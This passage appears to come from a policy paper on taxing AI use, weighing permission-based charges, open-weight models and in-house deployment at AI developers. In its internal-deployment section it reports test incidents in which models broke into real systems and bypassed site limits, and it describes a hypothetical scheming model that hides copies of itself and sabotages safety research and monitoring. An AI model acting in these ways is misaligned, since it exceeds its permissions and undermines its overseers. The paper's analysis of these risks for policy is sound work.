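The incident also raises the question of who should pay the tax. Three months after the breach, the government had not determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A tax law would have to name the taxpayer in advance, which is easy when one company builds and runs the agent, as here, but harder when a business combines one company's model with another's tools.

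### A worked example

Nobody appears to have proposed a tax on granted autonomy. The closest proposals use other bases:

- Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025), in *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, also want to use tax to limit harm from autonomous AI. But they would do it by making AI programs separate legal persons, each in its own corporate shell.
- Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens at the point of sale, whatever the agent is allowed to do.
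- TechRadar's *Can we tax the robots?* suggests a small levy on commercial AI use, such as agents that replace workers, to fund payments to the public.

The charge below is therefore a construction, meant only to show how such a tax could work:

charge = r × h × w

Here h is the number of hours an agent runs, w is a weight for its permissions, and r is the rate for an hour with a weight of 1. Insurers similarly multiply the amount of an activity by a risk rating.

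Suppose the booking company's research assistant does $100,000 of harm to outsiders once every 10 million hours, so its expected harm is one cent an hour. The operations agent does the same harm once every 100,000 hours, perhaps by deleting thousands of guests' bookings, so its expected harm is $1 an hour. If the tax rate is one cent an hour, the right weights are 1 for the research assistant and 100 for the operations agent. Each agent runs for 1,000 hours a month.

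| | Research assistant | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a month | 250 million | 250 million |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $10 | $1,000 |
| Token charge that raises $1,010 in total | $505 | $505 |
| Permission-weighted charge | $10 | $1,000 |

Now suppose the company has a person check every refund and deletion, and this person stops 80% of the harmful ones. The expected harm falls to $200 a month. If the weight falls from 100 to 20, the charge falls by $800 a month, and the company will hire the checker if that costs less than the saving, whereas hiring one would not reduce the token charge.

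The discount should depend on how much harm the checker prevents:

w = 100 × (1 − c)

In this formula, c is the share of harmful requests that the checker refuses. An auditor could estimate it by secretly inserting fake harmful requests. If the checker refuses 80 out of 100, the company's weight is 20, and if the checker refuses only five, it is 95. This deals with rubber-stamping better than counting approval steps does, though checkers might learn to recognise the fakes.

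The weights are the weakest part of the example. The five levels of Feng and colleagues are ranks, which don't show whether an approver-level agent is twice as dangerous as a consultant-level one or 50 times. Weights based on code-inspection scores would be no better. If a regulator gave one, two or three points for each of Cihon's five attributes and added them up, the highest total would be only three times the lowest, but the example needs weights for its two agents that differ by a factor of 100.

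Better weights would require incident reports that list the permissions of the agents involved. The Queenslander reports that Australia is expected to make reporting rogue agents mandatory. Such reports would help only if the government also knew how many hours similar agents had run without an incident.

At these rates, a single run like the one in the Medicare case would cost almost nothing. But a company that did a billion six-minute training and test runs, or 100 million hours, would owe $1 million with a weight of 1 and $100 million with a weight of 100. The difference could pay for a lot of work on sealing test environments off from the internet, provided the tax covers agents inside AI companies.

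### How companies could avoid the charge

The easiest way to lower the charge is to split an agent in two. The booking company could have a planner with no passwords do 990 of the 1,000 hours of work, then pass its decisions to an executor that holds the passwords and runs for the other ten. The charge would drop from $1,000 to $19.90, although the planner could still have the executor delete every booking.

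A tax office could respond by weighting each agent according to the combined permissions of all the agents it can instruct. The planner would then have a weight of 100 as well. But if every agent in a company can send messages to every other, this rule would give them all the top weight, including the research assistant. The rule would at least encourage companies to separate agents that don't need to communicate.

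Relabelling is harder to catch. A tool called "update booking" might also issue refunds, and an agent labelled read-only might use a browser where an employee is logged in to the bank. A company could claim an agent works under supervision when the supervisor is another AI model. Feng and colleagues deliberately count AI agents as possible users, which is reasonable for designing software, but a tax discount for human approval would need a stricter definition of "user".

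A company can also get around a limit on single actions by splitting them into smaller ones. An agent that may send $500 at a time without approval can send $10,000 in 20 payments, so the limit should apply to the daily total across all of a company's agents. The company could avoid a higher weight for long runs just as easily, by stopping the agent every hour and starting a new one with the old one's notes.

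An hourly charge would reward even honest companies for running their agents faster. Anthropic sells a version of one model that generates text 2.5 times as fast. If the operations agent's whole job sped up that much, the charge for the same refunds and deletions would fall from $1,000 to $400, and people would have less time to notice a mistake. Charging by the number of tool calls would remove the reward for speed, but one call can run a program that deletes 10,000 bookings.

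### What an auditor would need

To check a company's bill, an auditor would need at least these records:

- each change to an agent's permissions, with the time and the name of the person who made it
- each password or key the agent held, and when the company withdrew it
- each tool call, with the identity of the agent that made it and of any agent that started that one
- each request for approval, the answer, and how long the person took
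- each attempt that a security control blocked

Developers that sell models through an API can't supply most of this. Anthropic can't reliably group customers' requests into sessions and can't see whether a person later reviews an agent's work. The business that runs the agent would have to keep the logs and probably pay the tax. In the three-system example, the tax office would then deal with 2,000 businesses instead of one agent service.

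Those businesses would also write the logs used to tax them. Hoque and colleagues got false token counts past auditors who relied on the seller's material, so the tax office should compare the logs with records that the business doesn't control. For example, a bank's records show which payments an agent made, and a cloud company's records show how long the agent's programs ran.

The tax office could apply the top weight to any agent without good records, much as Sweden treated firms without nitrogen oxide meters. At these rates, the cost to ordinary users would be modest. In a later study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If the agent worked the whole time, the charge would be $20 a week without records, and 20 cents if its records justified the lowest weight.

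## Open-weight, self-hosted and on-device models

A charge on tokens, users or permissions works only if someone counts them. Companies that sell access to models already count tokens, but when a business downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, there is no sale that requires a count. The same is true when a developer uses its own models in-house.

### Four places to run the same model

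Suppose an accountancy firm wants an AI model to check invoices and chooses one with published weights. The firm has four options:

| Where the model runs | Who could pay the tax | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| With a cloud firm that sells access | The cloud firm | Tokens, customers and the requests themselves |
| On chips the accountants rent | The chip rental company or the accountants | Hours of chip use, and roughly what kind of work it was |
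| On the accountants' own servers | The accountants | Chip purchases and electricity use |
| On a laptop or phone | The maker or seller of the device | The sale of the device, and perhaps the download |

A cloud firm that sells access to a model is a seller like any other. The tax has to fall on the cloud firm because the model's developer may have no contact with the firm's customers.

Models run on rented chips are harder to tax. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrates this. To test the open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It sent no queries to Z.ai or to any firm that sells access to the model, so Z.ai had no tokens to count. The chip supplier could have charged by the hour, but the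 hourly charge would be the same whether the model was checking invoices or writing a computer virus. Ord also expects inference to spread over many more data centres than training does, which would weaken rules that make cloud companies check who their customers are.

If the accountancy firm ran the model on its own servers, it would have to report its own use. An inspector could compare the report with the firm's chip purchases, but the chips might have been idle or doing other work.

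When a model runs on a laptop or phone, tax authorities have hardly anything to inspect. A government could put a levy on each device, as several European countries do to compensate artists for private copying, but someone who never opened the model would pay the same as someone who ran it all night.

### How much use goes to open weights

The best data come from gateways, companies that pass customers' requests to many models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens sent through one gateway, OpenRouter. Open-weight models handled about a third of this traffic by late 2025. Chinese open models grew fastest, from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

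*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in a single week, counting only traffic with a named model. Aubakirova and colleagues had earlier thought the open-weight share had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30%.

The open-weight share of traffic rose similarly at a second gateway, Vercel. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports growth from 11% in April to 29% in June, and Vercel then reported 36% for July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a record of 62% for 22 August. That was a Saturday, when office work is light, so the report's average of about half over the previous two months is probably a better guide.

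These figures don't measure all AI use. Gateway customers are unusually willing to switch models, and people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly don't appear in the data. The OpenRouter study covers about as many tokens in total as Google's models were processing in one day by May 2026. On the other hand, gateways record only the first of the four cases, and nobody knows how many tokens people generate on rented chips, private servers and laptops.

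The gateway data also bear on whether a tax should be a fixed charge per token or a percentage of the price. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens but under 4% of spending, so a token from a closed model cost roughly ten times as much on average. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would have collected 29% of its revenue from open-weight use, while a 3% sales tax would have collected less than 4% of its revenue from it. A percentage tax therefore collects little from open-weight models, even where a seller meters them.

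### How far behind they are

If open-weight models were years behind the best closed ones, a tax that missed them would matter less. But the lag is now a matter of months:

- Across many benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.
- In hacking skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.
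- Also in hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, fall within this range. The model's hacking skills matched those of a closed model from February 2026, and its overall abilities matched those of one from December 2025. These figures don't show the gap between open and closed models shrinking steadily towards zero. AISI also warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

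Capable models take longer still to reach consumer hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are often tuned to do well on particular benchmarks, so the true delay may be longer. Osman's forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) is consistent with a longer delay. He expects a model of GLM-5.2's class to run on one such card in about 18 months, roughly two years after a closed model first reached that level.

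Phones are further behind. According to Tunguz, a free Google model that runs on a phone matched OpenAI's GPT-4o 23 months later, though only on one coding test. A tax on metered use would therefore cover less and less of the use of models at a given level of ability, as that use moves first to hosts abroad and private servers within months, then to gaming computers and eventually to phones.

### What the tax proposals do about it

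The three main proposals treat open models very differently. Digital Today reports that Cuban's exemption for open-source models and personal devices is meant to protect innovation. The exemption is the worst of the three approaches for pricing risk because it covers even the open models that cloud firms sell and whose use they could easily meter.

The exemption could widen the price gap between open and closed models. In AISI's tests, models attacked a simulated company network, using up to 100 million tokens per run. At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. If Cuban's charge were the full 50 cents per million tokens and applied to every token, the Claude run would cost $135 and the GLM run would still cost $46. The open model would go from about half the price of the closed one to about a third.

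Under Rep. Greg Casar's bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to his office. That could reach companies that run models on their own servers, which Cuban's plan would not. But the condition is unrelated to danger. A hospital that replaced ten clerks would owe the tax, while a criminal gang that used a model without replacing any workers would not.

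The tax would also be small. If a company processed a trillion tokens a year with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, those tokens would be worth about $460,000 at the price AISI used, and the bill's basic rate of 2% of market value would come to $9,200. In the three-system example, a trillion tokens of agent work caused $4 million of expected harm. A risk tax could still charge the company that deploys the model, as the bill does, since that company also decides what its agents may do.

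Irwin and colleagues take the problem of hidden use most seriously. They suggest research on two tools:

1. **A chip registry** would be an international record of who owns advanced AI chips. If a company owned 2,000 of them and reported no AI use, an inspector would know where to ask.
2. **Hardware attestation** would put the meter in the chip. A sealed part of the chip would sign a statement about the software it had run, and the owner could not alter it.

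Together, these measures might cover rented chips and large private servers. They would do little about laptops, and a registry would miss more of the dangerous use each year as the same abilities moved to cheaper hardware. Attestation could in principle identify the model as well as count its tokens, which would be more useful for a risk tax than a token count alone. It would also require the kind of government tracking that Luckey objected to.

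Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another. The exemption would remove much of the incentive to self-host, because firms would already pay no tax on the AI they buy for their work. But it would also leave business agents untaxed, and those are among the most important uses for a risk tax to cover.

### When the tax makes things worse

Customers who avoid the tax by switching to a model whose use isn't metered may end up with weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to help when an agent was building attacks step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. Anyone who hosts the weights can remove the refusals that remain. AISI says a developer can't monitor or withdraw private copies, or ban the people who use them.

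Suppose the agent service in the three-system example does $4 of expected harm per million tokens because its screening stops four fifths of the harm. The same work on an unmonitored model does $20. A tax leads customers to give up 10 trillion of the service's 100 trillion tokens a year, and some of those tokens reappear on unmonitored models:

| Share of lost tokens that reappear | Harm from the service | Harm from unmonitored use | Total |
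|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $360m | $0 | $360m |
| 10% | $360m | $20m | $380m |
| 20% | $360m | $40m | $400m |
| 50% | $360m | $100m | $460m |
| 100% | $360m | $200m | $560m |

Without the tax, total harm was $400 million. The tax therefore backfires once more than 20% of the lost tokens reappear, which is only 2% of the service's original volume. In general, total harm rises when

d > h / u

where d is the share of lost tokens that reappear, h is the harm per token on the monitored service and u is the harm per token elsewhere. The size of the tax doesn't affect this threshold unless it changes who leaves.

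The best tax rate also falls. Each token that leaves the service saves h of harm, but a share d of those tokens goes on to do u of harm somewhere else:

t* = h − d × u

If 10% of the lost tokens reappear, the best charge in the example drops from $4 to $2 per million tokens, and if 20% reappear, it drops to zero. At 30% it is minus $2, which means the government would do better to subsidise the monitored service.

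The weak point of this calculation is the fivefold difference in harm, because the customers who switch to avoid a tax are mostly honest. A shop that translates product listings is no more likely to misuse an open model than a closed one. Serious attackers would hardly notice the tax, and they already have a better reason to switch, since they can avoid being reported by using open models. For honest customers, the extra danger comes mainly from accidents and from agents that outsiders hijack, for example with instructions hidden in an email. CAISI found that publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, but that repeatedly refined attacks succeeded sooner against it than against the closed US models. If switching only doubles the harm per token, the tax increases total harm when more than half the lost tokens reappear on open models.

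Self-hosting is also expensive for small users, since chips cost far less per token when many requests share them. If self-hosting costs a business an extra $300,000 a year in staff and idle chips, avoiding a tax of $2 per million tokens saves it money only if it uses more than 150 billion tokens a year. The agent service's average customer uses 50 billion, so it would pay $100,000 in tax and stay, while a few of the heaviest users would leave.

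Switching to an open model at a cloud firm is much easier. Vercel reports that in July, Google's share of personal-assistant tokens on Vercel's gateway fell by more than half, while the share of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, more than tripled. If a government taxed closed models but exempted hosted open ones, customers could avoid the tax by making this easy switch. Taxing both at the same rate for the same danger would leave only harder ways to avoid the tax, though customers could still use a host in a country that doesn't collect it.

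### Whether costly inference keeps weights harmless

Ord argues that published weights, like stolen ones, are worth less if the model needs a great deal of inference to perform well, so their spread would be less dangerous.

This works best for people with little hardware. A gaming card that handled 1,000 tokens a second would finish a job of 100 million tokens in 28 hours, but a job of 10 billion would take almost four months. Anyone in a hurry would have to rent chips, and the rental company can at least keep records.

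But Ord makes an exception for attackers who need only a few tasks done, since they can afford heavy inference on each. Recent prices suggest that this exception is large. The $46 run in AISI's test let GLM-5.2 attempt an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the model stalled partway through, on a network with no active defenders. Even at 100 times the price, a run would cost $4,600, which is little to hackers hoping for a ransom of more than $1 million. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the newer GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Inference costs may deter someone who needs a separate run for each of a million victims, but one working attack on a browser can be used against many people.

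### A charge at release

If nobody can meter use after the weights are public, a government could charge the developer once, at publication, but the charge would have to cover all future use of the model. In the earlier formula, H = F + m × q, publication puts the harm that depends on use, m × q, beyond the developer's control.

Suppose a release adds $500 million of expected harm in its first year, and that this amount halves each year as defences improve and other open models catch up. The charge would equal the total expected harm, which approaches $1 billion. Waiting a year would avoid the first $500 million of harm and halve the charge. A release charge can therefore reward delay, which would be valuable because AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

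Like training, release is a single step by a known company, so the tax office needs to find it only once, and the charge can come before any harm. But a developer can't recall the copies after release, whereas it can still delete a model or improve its safeguards after training. The regulator can also test the finished model before release instead of guessing at its abilities from the amount of computing used to train it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated about three weeks after the model came out, so a test of this kind need not delay a release for long.

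Such a charge could amount to a ban. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a tenth of the charge in the example. A developer that gives its weights away collects little of their value, even if their benefit to others far exceeds the harm they do. AISI notes that open weights let users keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on a version that no company can withdraw, and that safety researchers can study them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, though a critic quoted in the article says attackers adapt faster than defenders. The charge should equal the harm minus the benefits to outsiders, which is probably zero or less for most open models. It therefore makes sense only for the few models whose abilities are dangerous enough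 to outweigh these benefits.

Developers of open-weight models may also be out of reach. The strongest of these models are Chinese, and a US or EU tax office can't bill a Chinese company that does no business in its jurisdiction. It could tax cloud firms that host the models, but privately run copies would go untaxed. Existing US oversight has a similar gap, since The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models doesn't cover open ones.

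A thief who publishes a closed model's weights won't pay a release charge, but a government could bill the developer as if it had released the model. This would give the developer a strong reason to guard its weights, though the bill would arrive after the damage had become permanent.

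## AI used inside the companies that develop it

A developer that uses its own closed model internally avoids a tax on AI sales because it already owns the model and doesn't have to buy it. A business that would otherwise buy AI can also avoid the tax, by self-hosting an open model.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that the most dangerous AI systems will run inside AI companies first. If so, a risk tax that applies only from the point of sale would begin after those systems were already in use.

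### Use without a sale

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and releases it in July. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before its release, as Stix and colleagues note. During that time, the model could do at least four kinds of work:

- **Research.** Agents design experiments, run them on the company's chips and analyse the results.
- **Training data.** The model writes problems and worked answers for its successor to learn from, as in distillation.
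- **Evaluations.** Staff run the model many times to find out what it can do, including how well it can hack.
- **Coding.** Amodei has said that AI generates about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

When a company uses its own AI internally, a sales tax collects nothing because there is no price, customer or invoice, and a charge per outside user also collects nothing. A tax on training compute applies to the model, and may cover the training data too, but it doesn't rise with later use.

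Taxing only sales also gives developers an advantage over everyone else. Fortune (2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said it was willing to pay a 10% tax on its AI token usage. A developer that built a competing search feature with its own model would pay no tax on the tokens it used. An outside group that bought access to study the model's safety would pay the tax, while the developer's team working on a more powerful successor would not.

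Internal use can still affect many people outside the company. Elon Musk has said that Grok will read every post and watch every video on X, more than 100 million a day, to choose what each user sees. Kwon and Casper give this as an example of internal use.

### Why loss of control may be likeliest here

The argument that in-house use is especially dangerous rests on four differences from ordinary customer use:

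1. Developers have their newest models in-house before outsiders can test them.
2. They may run these models with fewer safeguards. Researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request.
3. In-house agents can have much wider access, for example to the company's code, its chips and the software that launches training runs.
4. Some of them work on the next model, so a fault in one may carry over to its successors.

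In Stix and colleagues' worst case, a model schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The model cuts the cost of training by two thirds, so the developers trust it with more chips and authority. It then hides copies of itself, sabotages safety research that might expose it and weakens the monitoring meant to catch it. By the time anyone notices, the company and its partners may depend on the model for thousands of tasks.

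AI research done by AI would also leave people less time to notice. Stix and colleagues write the efficiency of AI algorithms after t years as

E(t) = E₀ × k^t

where E₀ is the efficiency at the start and k is the improvement per year. They take k to be 3 when people do the research. If AI researchers raise it to 9, a year's worth of progress takes only six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. This is a cautious version of what they describe, since work that really went three times as fast would raise k to 27 and take only four months.

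Much of this was conjecture in 2025. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they found no public evidence of what access companies gave their in-house systems. The step from wide access to a scheming model is also much more disputed than the four differences.

### What has gone wrong so far

More evidence appeared in 2026, mostly from evaluations. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to public versions, as is normal in such tests. The company said those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised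 real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Anthropic found three of the four incidents in its first scan, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found more transcripts that the scan had missed, and these included the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, reinforcement learning and other in-house work. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and the search found nothing else as serious.

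If each of the 481 million transcripts contained 20,000 tokens, a charge of $2 per million tokens would raise about $19 million, all from work that a sales tax does not cover. But the four transcripts with the break-ins would account for only 16 cents of that.

The rate of harm from in-house use, four incidents in 481 million transcripts or about one in 120 million, would be a poor basis for a tax because all four incidents came from one partner's faulty set-up. Checking the internet connection would have prevented them, while running 10% fewer evaluations would probably have made very little difference.

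Milder cases turned up in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

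US government agencies ran some of the websites whose limits Claude bypassed during Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Under a charge weighted by permissions, Anthropic would have owed less after that change.

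OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company committed to pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks and published an incident report, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Two independent testing organisations also published analyses.

These incidents support the claim that in-house models can do damage outside the company, but they are much weaker evidence of scheming. In the Anthropic break-ins, for example, the models treated real systems as part of an exercise, which is roughly what their instructions had led them to expect.

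### Is in-house use better supervised?

Developers can reply that they watch their own agents closely, know who the users are and control the machines. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also checked recent evaluations that it had run inside its own sandbox tooling, which is meant to isolate models from outside systems. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something off limits.

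That is evidence of good supervision, but some of the supervision is new. Axios reports that after the break-ins, Anthropic paused some training environments to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. An agent in a partner's badly configured environment may get none of this protection.

Before these incidents, Anthropic argued in a pilot risk report that its Summer 2025 frontier models posed no significant risk of acting autonomously in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. That may well have been true, but Anthropic was judging its own products, and its 2026 models are far more capable.

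Another reply is that the public can't misuse a model it can't reach. This removes most misuse risk, but an employee could still use a helpful-only model to commit a private crime, and Stix and colleagues worry that a few executives could use a very powerful one to seize political power.

The best objection to charging for in-house use is that some of it makes AI safer. According to Stix and colleagues, Google DeepMind expects AI eventually to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety research. A charge on every in-house token would make that research more expensive. An exemption for safety research would need the same policing as one for monitoring. It might also cover some dangerous work, because a scheming model would have a particularly strong motive to sabotage safety research.

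### Progress that outsiders can't see

Even a diligent tax office might not know that a developer had improved its model internally. Ord worries that a developer could use heavy inference during training to improve its best model repeatedly. If this works, he warns, the model could become substantially more intelligent without anyone outside the company knowing, and its release would be a more abrupt shock to the world. He thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

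Lawyers may disagree about how much internal use the EU's AI Act already covers. Ord reads the Act as starting oversight only once the developer places the model on the EU market. Kwon and Casper point out that the Act also covers systems put into service for a company's "own use", which could include internal deployment in the EU. But even on their reading, the developer must provide the detailed report on a model's abilities only when it places the model on the market.

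California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. As Kwon and Casper describe it, large developers must:

- publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- review their risk assessments before they release a frontier model or use it "extensively" in-house
- send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter
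- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and state whether internal use was involved

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions but allows only 72 hours for most incident reports.

Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could go from using a model for a few experiments in January to using it for half its research in June without reaching a clear point at which the duty begins. Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer assesses a system in January, then changes it a little every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the developer can treat each change as too small to report.

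These reports would be a weak basis for a tax bill. Developers send summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law provides a way to verify them. Kwon and Casper also don't mention any duty to report the tokens, hours or permissions of in-house agents. A legislature could add those figures to the quarterly summary much more easily than it could create a new reporting system.

A tax could help safety regulators with a problem that Kwon and Casper describe as circular. A regulator needs information to show that a system falls under its authority, but it can't demand that information until it has shown this. Companies already have to file tax returns whether or not anyone suspects them of anything, and Faivre and Cen count the existing systems for filing and auditing among the main advantages of taxes. New York's law partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to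 register and renew every two years, but the register doesn't list their internal systems.

### Putting a price on in-house tokens

One way to extend a sales tax to in-house use is to impute a price, taxing the developer as if it had bought the tokens from itself. Similarly, when a company sells goods to its own foreign subsidiary, the tax office can replace the invoice price with the one two unrelated companies would have agreed on.

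This method works best when unrelated companies trade the same thing, but nobody trades access to an unreleased model. The in-house research model in the three-system example uses 50 trillion tokens a year. With four tokens read for every one written, those tokens would be worth $720 million at the price of Claude Fable 5.2 and $9 million at the price of GPT-6 Luna. The developer would argue for a price close to Luna's, and the tax office for Fable's price or higher.

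Rep. Greg Casar's bill would apply its 3% rate to certain transactions between related companies as well as to ordinary sales, according to PolicyRisk. If a developer put its research laboratory in a separate company and sold it those tokens for $720 million, the tax would be $21.6 million. If the researchers worked for the developer itself, the danger would be the same, but there would be no transaction between companies to tax.

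The bill's other calculation charges 2% of the market value of tokens "processed", which could include in-house use. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar describes it as applying to tokens that companies sell, which suggests that in-house use is excluded. Including it may not change the tax, because a company pays only the larger of the two amounts. A developer with $10 billion of sales would owe $300 million on them. Adding $720 million of in-house tokens to the other calculation would bring that amount to only about $214 million, so the developer would still owe $300 million. In-house use would raise the developer's tax only if it were worth more than $5 billion, and the bill excludes some research.

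A fixed charge per token needs no imputed price, just a count. The table compares what each approach would collect on the in-house research model:

| Tax | Amount due on the research model |
|---|---|
| 3% of sales | $0 |
| 3% of imputed value, at Luna's price | $0.27m |
| 3% of imputed value, at Fable's price | $21.6m |
| Casar's bill, if the researchers work for the developer itself | $0 |
| $1.54 per million tokens on all use, in-house included | $77m |
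| **Expected harm** | **$500m** |

The fixed charge works best, but it is the same for a research agent's token as for a chatbot's. It also relies on the developer's own token counts, because internal use produces no customer invoices to check them against.

Metering whole data centres, as Faivre and Cen discuss, would avoid relying on those counts. Utilities already measure the electricity and water a data centre uses, whether it is answering a customer's question or running an in-house experiment. However, it is hard to separate AI from a data centre's other work. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind search results counts as AI use if those results later help to train a model. The answer would matter a lot for Google, but much less for a company that only does AI.

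In-house use of AI is the easiest kind to move abroad, because no customer is waiting for a quick answer. Irwin and colleagues would tax AI where the customer is. This stops companies from avoiding the tax on ordinary sales by moving the computing abroad, but in-house use has no customer and so no place to be taxed. A government could instead tax in-house use where the researchers work, but some companies would then open laboratories elsewhere.

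### Would a leading developer slow down?

Suppose the research model lets its developer release the next model a month early, and the company values that lead at $1 billion. The company would pay the $77 million charge, and it would still pay if the charge were $500 million, the full expected harm.

In the coal example, the factory owner also keeps burning any coal worth more than the damage it does. But part of a research lead's value comes from taking customers from rivals, which benefits the company but not society. If that part is $700 million, society gains only $300 million from the early release and bears $500 million of expected harm. The company goes ahead anyway, even though the government has set the risk tax correctly.

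Competition to be first makes this worse. Stix and colleagues expect companies to see the race to human-level AI as "winner takes all", and a company that believes this will value a month's lead at far more than $1 billion. A tax on every competitor would at least avoid putting the first company to slow down at a disadvantage.

A charge could still change how a developer uses its models, even if it doesn't change whether the developer uses them. As with providers' screening, if the rate fell as the harm did, the developer would have a reason to pay for better monitoring and narrower permissions, however much it valued its lead over competitors.

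Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful. If a month's lead is worth $1 billion, a 14-day delay costs about $460 million, six times the token charge. Unlike a tax on all in-house tokens, the wait lets safety research start immediately. So far, Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capabilities research, and it can end the experiment at any time.

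A fourteen-day wait is short for a model that a company uses in-house for six months. At the faster rate of progress in Stix and colleagues' example, AI algorithms would become about 9% more efficient in fourteen days. The wait is useful mainly if the developer uses it to run tests that could keep the model out of research altogether, because waiting alone does not make a scheming model less dangerous.

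## Road charging as a precedent for metering use

Governments have long taxed people according to how much they use something dangerous. Driving wears out roads, delays other drivers, injures people and pollutes the air, and most countries have charged for these harms through a fuel tax. The tax is easy to collect because a few fuel companies pay it and drivers don't have to file anything. But fuel use is only a proxy for the harm driving causes, and it is becoming less accurate.

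A tax of 30 cents a gallon comes to 1.5 cents a mile in a car that does 20 miles per gallon, 0.75 cents in one that does 40, and nothing in an electric car. All three take up about the same space in traffic. A charge per mile would be the same for all three, and several governments are moving from fuel taxes to distance charges for this reason.

### What corresponds to what

| On the road | In AI |
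|---|---|
| Fuel | Operations (FLOP) used in inference |
| Distance | Tokens, or the hours that agents run |
| Vehicle weight | What the model can do and what its user lets it do |
| Place | The systems an agent acts on, such as a test server or a hospital's network |

A tax on computing operations collects less for the same amount of use as models become more efficient, just as a fuel tax collects less per mile as engines become more efficient. A model on a private server can also avoid the tax while posing most of the usual risk, much as an electric car avoids fuel tax but still does most of the usual damage to roads.

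Heavy vehicles do far more damage to roads per mile than light ones. Engineers' rule of thumb is that wear rises with the fourth power of the load on an axle, so doubling the load does about 16 times the damage. A lorry's weight is easy to measure, but there is no agreed equivalent for measuring how much risk each unit of AI use adds.

### Charging by odometer

New Zealand passed its first law on road user charges in 1977, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Road user charges system*. Owners of diesel, electric and heavy vehicles pay in advance for each kilometre, at a rate that depends on weight. The rate for light vehicles is NZ$76 per 1,000 km. Owners of petrol cars pay a fuel tax of about 70 cents a litre, which comes to NZ$35 per 1,000 km for a car that burns five litres per 100 km.

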